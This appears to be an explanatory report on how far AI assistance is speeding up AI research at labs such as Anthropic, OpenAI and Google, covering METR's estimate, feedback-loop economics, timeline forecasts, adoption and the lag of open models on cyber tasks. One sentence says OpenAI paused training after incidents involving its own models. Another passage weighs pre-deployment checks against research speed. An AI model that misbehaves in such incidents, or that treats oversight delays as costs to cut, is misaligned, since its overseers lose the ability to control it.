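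Requests for help are better evidence about delays. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped its sessions. Posts in one of the main support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. A researcher whose agent can fix a broken experiment doesn't have to wait for a colleague. OpenAI hasn't said how many hours this saves.

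In a more controlled test, Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

The 52× result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and engineers have already optimized the code for frontier runs. Anthropic therefore warns against reading the figure as a real training speed-up. The test is more useful for comparing models with each other and with people.

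In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a goal it had set a year earlier. It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI relied on its own measurements to judge that it had met the goal. In the months before the announcement, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

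### How much research does Claude lead?

Anthropic tried to cover all these kinds of work with a single index. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI is not used, to AL5, where AI works without a person involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

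Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and Claude had not reached AL5 in any area. Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard way to measure this and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky.

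Even if the ratings are accurate, the index could rise without research getting any faster. Suppose a company has 100 tasks and AI leads 10 of them. AI then makes 20 minor tasks easy enough to be worth doing, and leads those as well. Its share rises from 10% to 25%, but the original 100 tasks take as long as before. Something like this happens at Anthropic, where people use Claude for cleanup work they had put off for years.

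### Training and testing the model

The clearest public example of an AI-found improvement in a frontier system comes from AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind described in May 2025. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to improve computer programs. The models propose changes, automated tests score each new version, and the models then build on the best ones.

Google used AlphaEvolve on one of the programs that multiply large matrices during Gemini's training. The program splits each matrix into tiles, and AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the tile size. This made the program 23% faster on average and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. Judging from those two figures, the program accounted for only about 5% of training time, so the effect on the total was small.

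A 1% saving on a 90-day run is less than a day, or about $1 million if the run cost $100 million. AlphaEvolve saved the engineers more time. Google said this kind of work had taken experts weeks and now took days of automated experiments. These are Google's own measurements.

AI can also reduce the time lost to failures. In one case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the faulty setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this work would normally take two to three days.

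Neither kind of help changes the main reason training takes so long, which is the huge amount of arithmetic the chips have to do. Developers can use more efficient methods to finish sooner or to train a better model in the same time. Frontier training runs have grown longer since 2020, which suggests that developers have mostly chosen the better model.

Testing is the stage with the least evidence. AI can write test questions and read through a model's answers, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a figure for how much time this saves in safety testing. Capable agents can also slow development, as when OpenAI paused training in 2026 after incidents involving its own models.

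### How the slower stages limit the total

Suppose an improvement takes 12 months to get from idea to trained model, and four of those months are coding. If AI makes coding five times as fast, the coding takes 0.8 months. The other eight months don't change, so the total is 8.8 months and the whole path is about 1.36 times as fast (12 / 8.8).

This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a stage takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the overall speed-up is

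1 / ((1 − p) + p / s).

Here p is one third and s is 5. Even if coding took no time, the path would still take eight months, so the overall speed-up could not exceed 1.5.

The table divides the other eight months among the remaining stages. All the numbers are invented.

| Stage | Months without AI | Coding 5× faster | Ideas 2× and experiments 1.5× faster as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
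| Coding | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Experiments | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **12** | **8.8** | **7.3** |
| **Overall speed-up** | | **1.36×** | **1.64×** |

In the last column, AI speeds up three of the five stages, but the path is still more than half its original length. To halve it, the company would have to cut another 1.3 months, for example by training for less time.

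Human review makes the gain smaller. If one of the four coding months is spent on review and only the writing gets faster, coding takes 1.6 months and the total is 9.6 months, an overall speed-up of 1.25×.

AI assistance should shorten the path more for post-training methods than for new architectures or pretraining optimizers, which need a new pretraining run. If a post-training method takes six months to adopt, including three months of coding, making the coding five times as fast cuts the total to 3.6 months, a speed-up of 1.67×.

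### Has progress at Anthropic doubled?

To assess the combined effect of all these changes, METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data on training, staffing and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, Infobae reports.

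METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI assistance now accounts for about 80% of it. METR's benchmark trend suggests that the pace is 1.9 times what it was. If that is right and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. Faster coding alone could not have made a difference that large in the hypothetical 12-month path.

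The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies, possibly because part of Anthropic's rise came from catching up with its rivals. METR also warns that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the later pace look faster. Because the benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to check, they may exaggerate how much the models have improved at real work.

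Anthropic's own estimates were lower at first. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi, and Anthropic did not find a sustained doubling. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times, excluding the unreleased models that METR later included. The estimates differ by less than METR's margin of error, so it is unclear from the public evidence whether Anthropic's pace has doubled.

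Whether AI has sped up research matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Based on her reading of the report and the policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

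METR's finding is better evidence of faster research than of faster absorption, because a company's models could improve twice as fast if it adopted twice as many methods, even if each took as long to adopt as before. Measuring absorption would require a company to publish the dates when it first tested each method and first used it in a full training run.

### Why agents can help even if they often fail

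In September the technology writer Naam accepted in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI was already helping to improve itself, but he saw no evidence of a coming explosion in capabilities. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam's reasons included that OpenAI's agents could automate only short pieces of research and that he saw no sign yet of faster progress.

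METR's report, published two months later, is evidence against the second point, at least for Anthropic. The first point has more support. OpenAI has since published newer data on how often its agents succeed at real tasks, and Google has published a similar chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used both to estimate how long a task, measured in human working time, agents can complete 80% of the time. He got about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear instructions, impossible tasks and faulty tools.

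On METR's benchmark, by contrast, Claude Mythos Preview could complete four-hour tasks 80% of the time. The task lengths estimated for newer models from their ECI scores are 33 times Naam's figure for OpenAI and 41 times his figure for Google.

Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task's length by the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and someone who knows the subject well might be up to ten times as fast. Correcting for the full tenfold difference would still leave agents three to four times worse at real work than the benchmark suggests. Naam attributes this to real work being messier than benchmark tasks, which people design so that a computer can grade them.

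OpenAI's data have problems too. The company used an AI system to judge whether each task succeeded, and estimated how long a person would have taken. Researchers may also give agents harder problems as the agents improve, which would keep the success rate down.

Short tasks can also add up to a speed-up. Suppose a task would take a researcher four hours. An agent gets it wrong at first, the researcher spends 30 minutes correcting it, and the agent then finishes. The agent needed help, but the researcher still saved three and a half hours. METR heard that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people in this way. Naam's numbers are a strong objection to forecasts that agents will soon do research alone, but they don't rule out the acceleration that METR found.

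### Is computation for experiments the limit?

People disagree most about what happens once coding takes little time. A company still has to test its ideas, and experiments already take up most of the computation that leading companies use for research. If each idea needs a fixed amount of computation to test, a company with ten times as many ideas and no more chips will only have more ideas waiting to be tested.

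Anthropic says its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. OpenAI calls computation a "gating factor" and thinks it may matter more as other obstacles shrink.

OpenAI's records from August 2026 also show how quickly researchers find uses for spare chips. When new security rules restricted work on Astra, the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning experiments on models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. OpenAI's researchers evidently had other experiments they wanted to run, but the shift doesn't show how valuable those experiments were.

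The best argument on the other side is that the amount of progress a company gets from its computation isn't fixed. A simple formula separates the parts:

improvements = (C / c) × q.

C is the computation available for experiments, c the amount each experiment uses, and q the share of experiments that lead to an improvement. Suppose a company has 1,000 units of computation, each experiment uses 100, and one in ten works. It runs ten experiments and gets one improvement. If AI reduces the computation each experiment uses to 80 units and helps researchers choose experiments so that one in five works, the company runs 12.5 experiments and gets 2.5 improvements from the same 1,000 units.

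AI can probably lower c by making code run faster, catching bugs before an experiment starts and stopping bad runs early. It's less clear that AI can raise q. In Anthropic's test of research judgment, models often improved on a researcher's bad choice but seldom on a good one. A method that works in a small model may also fail in a large one, so better judgment can't replace every large test. The largest tests take weeks or months of training, however well researchers choose them.

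Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, is more optimistic. According to Noahpinion, he compares AI research with mathematics, where models went from unreliable arithmetic to solving famous problems in about three years. He expects AI, through persistence, to find many improvements that people have missed. But a computer can check a formal proof cheaply, while checking whether a training method works at frontier scale can cost millions of dollars.

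METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computation that would stop Anthropic from progressing over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Outsiders can't check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted the analysis.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas attribute much of the acceleration in AI progress to rising spending. In their analysis, progress has become faster, but each further step has cost more. Naam notes that they leave open how much of the gain came from AI.

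This doesn't necessarily contradict METR. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation, but a company can also spend more on experiments, data and staff. If Anthropic's computation for experiments grew much faster after October 2025, some of the gain METR credits to AI could have come from running more tests. If it didn't, Anthropic got more out of each experiment, and computation limits progress less than the pessimists think. Anthropic could help settle the question by publishing how much computation it used for experiments each month and how many of the changes it tested ended up in a model.

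## How would a shorter path change when more capable systems arrive?

A shorter delay could bring more capable systems forward by a few months or by much more, depending on whether the delay falls once or keeps falling, or whether the shorter delay lets each model help build the next one sooner. The calculations for these cases use invented delays, so they are illustrations rather than forecasts.

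### A delay that falls once

Suppose research adds 15 points a year to the best ECI score, about the pace since April 2024, and each new model uses the research of eight months earlier. The best score at time t is then

C(t) = C₀ + r(t − d),

where r is the pace of research, d is the delay and C₀ is a constant. The eight-month delay keeps the best model 10 points below the level it would reach if developers could use every finding immediately.

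If developers cut the delay to four months, the shortfall is only 5 points. A model that would have arrived in September 2028 arrives in May 2028, and one due in September 2030 arrives in May 2030. Every level of capability comes four months sooner, but the frontier still rises by 15 points a year.

The shift to a shorter path could be mistaken for a lasting acceleration. If developers took a year to shorten the path, the best score would rise by 20 points in that year and by 15 in the next.

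### A delay that keeps falling

Now suppose the delay falls by two months every year. Each year's new models then take in 14 months of research instead of 12, so the best score rises by

15 × 14 / 12 = 17.5 points a year.

A delay can't fall below zero, so if it starts at eight months, the faster pace can last at most four years. In practice it would end sooner, because testing and training always take time. If developers could never cut the delay below four months, the pace would return to 15 points after two years.

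The table compares the cases, assuming that the single cut takes place during the first year.

| Years from now | Delay stays at 8 months | Single cut to 4 months | Delay falls 2 months a year to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 20 | 17.5 |
| 2 | 30 | 35 | 35 |
| 4 | 60 | 65 | 70 |
| 6 | 90 | 95 | 100 |

*ECI points above today's best model (illustration)*

Even when the delay disappears, the frontier ends up only 10 points higher than it would have been, which is eight months of progress.

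The same arithmetic suggests that faster absorption alone didn't cause the acceleration of 2024, when growth in the best ECI score rose from about 8 points a year to 15. For a falling delay to explain all of it, each year's models would have had to absorb almost 23 months of research. The delay would then have had to shrink by about 10.5 months a year, or roughly 25 months between April 2024 and September 2026. Ten of the twelve adoption lags in the earlier table were shorter than that, so they couldn't have shrunk by that much.

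### Models that help build their successors

The effect can be much larger if researchers use each new model to develop the next one. Suppose every generation multiplies a company's research output by 1.5. A company with a new generation every six months multiplies its output by 2.25 each year (1.5²), while a company with one every three months multiplies it by about 5.1 (1.5⁴). After two years, the first company's output has grown about 5-fold and the second's about 26-fold.

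This comparison assumes that three months of work improves a model as much as six months did. But a company that halves its cycle has half as much time for research on each generation and, with the same chips, half as much computation. If the shorter cycle only splits the same gain into two smaller steps, each step multiplies output by the square root of 1.5, or about 1.22. Four such steps multiply output by 2.25 in a year, the same as with the longer cycle.

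A realistic case probably lies between these two. Suppose a company improves its research output by 50% of the starting level in six months, or by 25% in three. If it gives its researchers the better model every three months, they can use it to make the next improvement, and output grows by a factor of 1.25⁴, or about 2.44, a year. The effect is the same as compounding interest quarterly instead of twice a year. Even if researchers got every improvement immediately, output would grow by a factor of only about 2.72 a year.

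| Cycle | Gain per generation | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.5× | 2.25× |
| 3 months, same gain split in two | 1.22× | 2.25× |
| 3 months, half as much added each time | 1.25× | 2.44× |
| 3 months, full gain each time | 1.5× | 5.06× |

Giving researchers better tools sooner therefore helps only a little by itself. To reach 5.1 times a year, the company would also have to make each generation's improvement in half the time.

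The cycle runs from the day researchers can use one model to the day they can use the next, so its length depends on internal access rather than public release. The median OpenAI researcher used about $150 worth of coding agents a day from June into July 2026 and about $600 worth by late August. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, guesses that the jump began when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, researchers were working with it more than a month before OpenAI released it on 3 September. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff estimated an unreleased model helped them about twice as much as Mythos 5 had a few months earlier.

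A company can hold each model back from customers for another three months without slowing its own research, provided its researchers already have the model. But a delay before internal use slows research if the researchers need each model to build the next. For example, adding a month of checks before internal use would lengthen a three-month cycle to four months. With growth of 1.5 times per generation, yearly growth would then fall from 5.1 times to 3.4 times.

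### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

These examples use an assumed gain per generation. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to work out how large that gain must be for progress to keep accelerating by itself. Recursive self-improvement usually means AI systems helping to create better AI systems, but people use the term in several ways, so the economists defined a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which capabilities grow faster and faster even if the company adds no people or chips.

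They started with a standard economic model of innovation:

new improvements = L^λ · A^(1−β).

L is the number of researchers, A is algorithmic efficiency, and algorithmic progress is the growth of A. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. In most industries, improvements become harder to find quickly enough that steady progress takes more and more researchers.

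AI adds a loop to this model. Better algorithms produce a more capable AI system, which helps researchers find better algorithms. To measure the strength of the loop, the economists multiplied three quantities:

- the return to research, which is the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort
- the increase in research effort from one more ECI point
- the increase in ECI from more efficient algorithms

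Progress accelerates by itself if the product is greater than 1.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, meaning that 1% more research effort makes algorithms 1% more efficient, because both had roughly tripled each year. They estimated from Epoch AI's data that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points have to produce another 1% gain, which takes 1% more research effort. A full point must therefore raise research effort by about 1% / 0.065, or 15%.

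Nobody has measured the increase, so the economists made a rough estimate from two Claude models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, researchers couldn't clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey, each point raised productivity by about 9%, since 1.09^16 is about 4.

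Because 9% is less than 15%, the economists concluded that the feedback wasn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger. They thought the fourfold figure was very likely too high. Engineers' time is also only one input to research, so making engineers 9% more productive raises total research effort by less than 9%.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the first eight points made researchers only 1.2 times as productive and the last eight accounted for the rest of the fourfold gain, each of the last eight would have raised productivity by about 16%, just above the threshold.

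The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithms improve and how fast research effort grows. If efficiency grows 10-fold a year, as Anson Ho guessed, instead of threefold, the same formula lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If effort grows faster without faster progress, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. The calculation is mainly useful for identifying what companies would need to measure.

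METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled doesn't contradict the economists, because AI can make research twice as fast without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. Below the threshold, the extra speed fades unless the company keeps adding staff and chips, which leading companies have been doing.

### What could stop the loop?

A loop can pass the threshold for a while and then weaken. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and give the example of a system that depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half the computation, making the improvable one ten times as efficient cuts the total to 55% of the original, and even eliminating its computation entirely leaves 50%. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the other algorithm too.

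*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the apples it can reach, while people still have to pick the higher ones. Agents may likewise make many quick improvements to an algorithm and then run out of easy ones. In that case, extrapolating from the early gains would overestimate later progress.

Training computation could also limit the loop, because some methods help only in large models. The economists illustrate this with an extreme formula, C = min(A, T) · T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computation. If A is 20 and T is 10, capability is 100. Doubling A changes nothing, while doubling T raises capability to 400. Under this formula, getting better algorithms into models sooner wouldn't help until the company had more chips. But companies may have found so many methods that need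 scale because they were scaling up anyway. If chips became scarce, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work in smaller models.

Finally, AI might speed up only the kinds of progress that computers can check easily. It could then keep getting better at optimizing code and solving mathematics problems while improving slowly at choosing research questions or doing less well-defined work. More broadly capable systems would arrive later.

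In a slower loop, better models bring in revenue, which pays for chips, data and staff. Release delays do matter here, because a company can't sell a model it hasn't released. The economists left this loop out of their rough calculation.

### How the AI Futures Project treats research speed

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published the best-known forecasts that include this kind of feedback. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a scenario in which AI increasingly automates AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that their median dates were later. In a forecast with a long tail of late dates, 2027 can be more likely than any other year even if most of the probability falls after it.

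The AI Futures Project's next model, *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. A significant part of the change came from assuming that, until AI can do all the coding, it will speed up research less than the earlier model had assumed.

The new model tracks effective compute, which combines training computation with the efficiency of the methods. Staff, chips and AI assistance affect how fast effective compute grows, which determines when each milestone arrives. A company reaches the first milestone, the Automated Coder, when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

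The dates moved earlier again in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. After switching to a newer version of METR's task-length measure and adding newer models, they thought the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need to handle with 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one.

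That last change shows a weakness of the method, because nobody knows what task length corresponds to full automation. So in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to set the target, one based on revenue and one on how much AI speeds up software engineers. They preferred the second. It subtracts 1 from the speed-up to get the part AI adds, then estimates how quickly that part doubles. If engineers are 3 times as fast with AI, the added part is 2. After one doubling it is 4, and they are 5 times as fast. These changes made the forecasts only slightly earlier.

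On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report on Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate. METR had put the pace at 1.9 times the historical rate and attributed 80% of the increase to AI, which gives about the same number (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72).

Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance in even the group's most aggressive forecast. All the forecasters now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

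Lifland and colleagues used several methods, and comparing them shows how much the forecast depends on further acceleration. One extrapolates the recent improvement in "research taste", the skill of choosing what to work on. It assumes that automation won't speed up progress any further, and gives July or September 2027, depending on whether it includes uncertainty in the inputs. The full model includes further automation. Its median moved to February 2027 when the forecasters kept only the versions that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November.

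The full model's date is five to seven months earlier. Further automation doesn't explain all of that difference, because the versions of the full model usually also assume that AI already had better research taste in September 2026. The date moved later when the forecasters also required the versions to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. Extrapolating from staff estimates of their own productivity gave an even later date, mid-2028.

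### How much weight can METR's estimate bear?

The November forecasts depend heavily on one company and one measurement. The forecasters say METR's report was the biggest reason they changed their forecasts. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for why its estimate across all developers is lower, at 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If 1.4 is more accurate and AI still accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.3 rather than 1.7.

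Some people who accept that research is accelerating still give later dates. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little below 50%. It also warns that a small error in the estimated rate of acceleration can move the date a lot.

Naam disagrees more strongly, arguing that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's benchmark would predict. Those forecasts depend on continued rapid growth as well as on current task lengths. However, harder tasks could explain some of the slow growth.

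### An expert panel with a different target

A broader group forecasts much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, reports forecasts from a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and members of the public. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Without that assumption, the median dates would be later.

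The panel was forecasting AGI, meaning a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A Superhuman AI Researcher is a different milestone, and a company could automate its own AI research long before AI could do the work of a top lawyer, teacher and architect. Most panelists would also have to agree that AGI existed, which could add some time.

The different target doesn't explain the whole gap. Lifland and colleagues also forecast a system that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is at least as demanding as the panel's AGI. They put its chance of arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%. The two groups also disagree about how quickly AI will improve, and probably about whether automated research would quickly lead to AI that can do everything else.

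Timing explains some of the disagreement too. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before METR studied Anthropic, while the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts because of that study. The panel's next answers will show how much the new evidence changes the views of people who were more sceptical.

In an earlier survey about faster research, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. The median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace is based on benchmark scores rather than effective compute, but it makes those probabilities look low.

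### Counting the same speed-up twice

If the delay was already shrinking during the years the current capability trend covers, the trend already includes the effect. A forecaster who steepens the trend because they think research now reaches models sooner would then be counting that effect twice.

Suppose the delay has been falling by two months a year, as in the earlier illustration, and the forecaster observes a rise of 17.5 points a year. A model 35 points better than today's is then two years away. If the forecaster multiplies the trend by 14/12 to allow for faster absorption, the predicted pace rises to 20.4 points a year and the predicted wait falls to about 21 months, which is more than three months too short. The forecaster may even need to lower the trend, because if the delay has just reached its minimum, progress will slow to 15 points a year and the model will take 28 months.

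AI assistance creates the same problem. Anthropic's recent pace already includes the help its researchers got from AI, so a forecaster shouldn't extend that pace and then multiply it by 1.7. Adding an increase is reasonable if AI is likely to help more in future than it has so far. Lifland and colleagues extend the recent pace in their simple extrapolation and add only further automation in the full model.

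A forecaster can also double count when combining several methods. METR's estimate and Anthropic's index of how much work Claude leads both partly measure the effect of AI on Anthropic's research in 2026. If forecasts based on them agree, that is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

Forecasts can also be too late if they count the release delay twice. A trend fitted to release dates already includes that delay, so a forecaster who extends it to predict a public release shouldn't add several months for testing. To estimate when a company's own researchers will have the model, the forecaster should subtract the time between internal use and release.

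## Would effects on the economy and on safety work also come sooner?

If a shorter research path brings a model out four months sooner, its effects may not come four months sooner. Companies have to adopt a model before it changes the economy, attackers have to get access to it before they can misuse it, and researchers need time to study it.

Suppose an insurance company needs three years to rebuild its claims department around AI. If it is waiting only for a good enough model, and that model arrives in May 2028 instead of September, the new department will be finished four months earlier. But if the company must first replace its record system, which will take until 2029, the earlier model makes no difference. The rebuilding can't start until both the model and the company are ready, and faster research only makes the model ready sooner.

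### Do models or organizations set the pace?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that how soon AI affects the economy depends on how quickly organizations change. They distinguish between better AI methods, products that use those methods, and the adoption of those products, which they expect to take decades. They give the example of factory owners, who gained little from simply replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when owners redesigned their buildings and the way people worked, which took about 40 years. In fields such as medicine, where mistakes can kill, safety requirements slow adoption further.

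Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that companies will need to reorganize less to use better AI. A company has to build software and new procedures around a chatbot, but an agent that could do everything a remote employee does could join much as a new hire would. If he is right, the economic effects could stay modest for years and then jump when agents reach that level. Even such an agent would need access to the company's records, though, and someone would have to answer for its mistakes.

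Agents don't seem to have reached that level yet. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch concluded that AI could not yet automate its jobs. Epoch is only one small organization, but its work happens on computers and should be easier to automate than most.

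Business surveys show AI use growing steadily, without a jump. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question. At that pace, half of firms would be using AI in almost five more years. The best ECI score has recently risen by about 10 points every eight months, so models are changing much faster than the number of firms that use them. But the share of firms using AI doesn't show how much each firm uses it or whether the firm produces more as a result.

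Software is a useful test of the second question because programmers adopted AI early. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of why. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as frequent, coding would account for about 36% of the work behind a release. The rest might be design, testing and review. This calculation assumes that more activity means faster work, which may be too generous. It also uses the largest effect, a 180% increase, rather than the average. The lack of extra downloads suggests a further delay, because new software adds little to the economy until people use it.

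These data fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account well, but they don't refute Aschenbrenner's, since he also expects slow progress until agents can replace a whole employee. Better evidence would come from firms that give similar work to agents of different abilities. Adoption should speed up as models improve if the more capable agents need much less new software and supervision, but it probably won't if firms have to make just as many changes for each new agent.

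Faster copying could also speed up adoption by lowering prices. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on cybersecurity tasks that they could solve every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Those figures use the developers' advertised prices, and the saving may be smaller on other work. A firm that found the first model too expensive might adopt the second, even though the second model can do nothing new.

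### Time to prepare for misuse

Lower prices also help criminals. Helen Toner, who studies AI policy at Georgetown University, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that governments can't permanently stop a dangerous capability from spreading, because developers can reproduce it more cheaply every year. She suggested strengthening society's defenses during the "adaptation buffer", the period between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability.

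A shorter research path doesn't necessarily shorten the time defenders have to prepare between the leading company's release and its followers' releases. If all the companies release their models four months sooner, the danger comes sooner but the gap stays the same. Defenders lose time only if the followers speed up more than the leader.

Losing a few months can matter a lot. Suppose security teams need four months to find and fix the worst flaws in a program and another month to deliver the fixes to users. If attackers get a comparable model after ten months, the defenders finish with five months to spare. If attackers get it after five months, the defenders finish just in time, and any delay leaves some users exposed.

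Defenders also need access to the capability during this period. A company that keeps a model entirely to itself delays its misuse but also prevents outside security teams from using it. Anthropic chose a limited release for Claude Mythos Preview, giving selected defenders access through a program called Project Glasswing. These defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

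### How long before open models can do the same?

AISI and others have measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed models in cybersecurity. AISI used two kinds of tests. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The second measures how far a model gets through an attack on a simulated computer network. One such attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

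Two other estimates combine larger sets of results. Lyptus Research applied METR's task-length measure to 291 cybersecurity tasks (summarized in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used a cybersecurity version of the ECI. Epoch AI built this version from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack.

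| Estimate | Open models | Tests | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Released January to September 2025 | Internal tests | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Almost 7 |
| AISI | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Short tasks | 5 |
| AISI | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Simulated networks | More than 7 |
| Lyptus Research | Open models in general | 291 tasks | 5.7 |
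| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 | About fifteen benchmarks | 6 to 7 |

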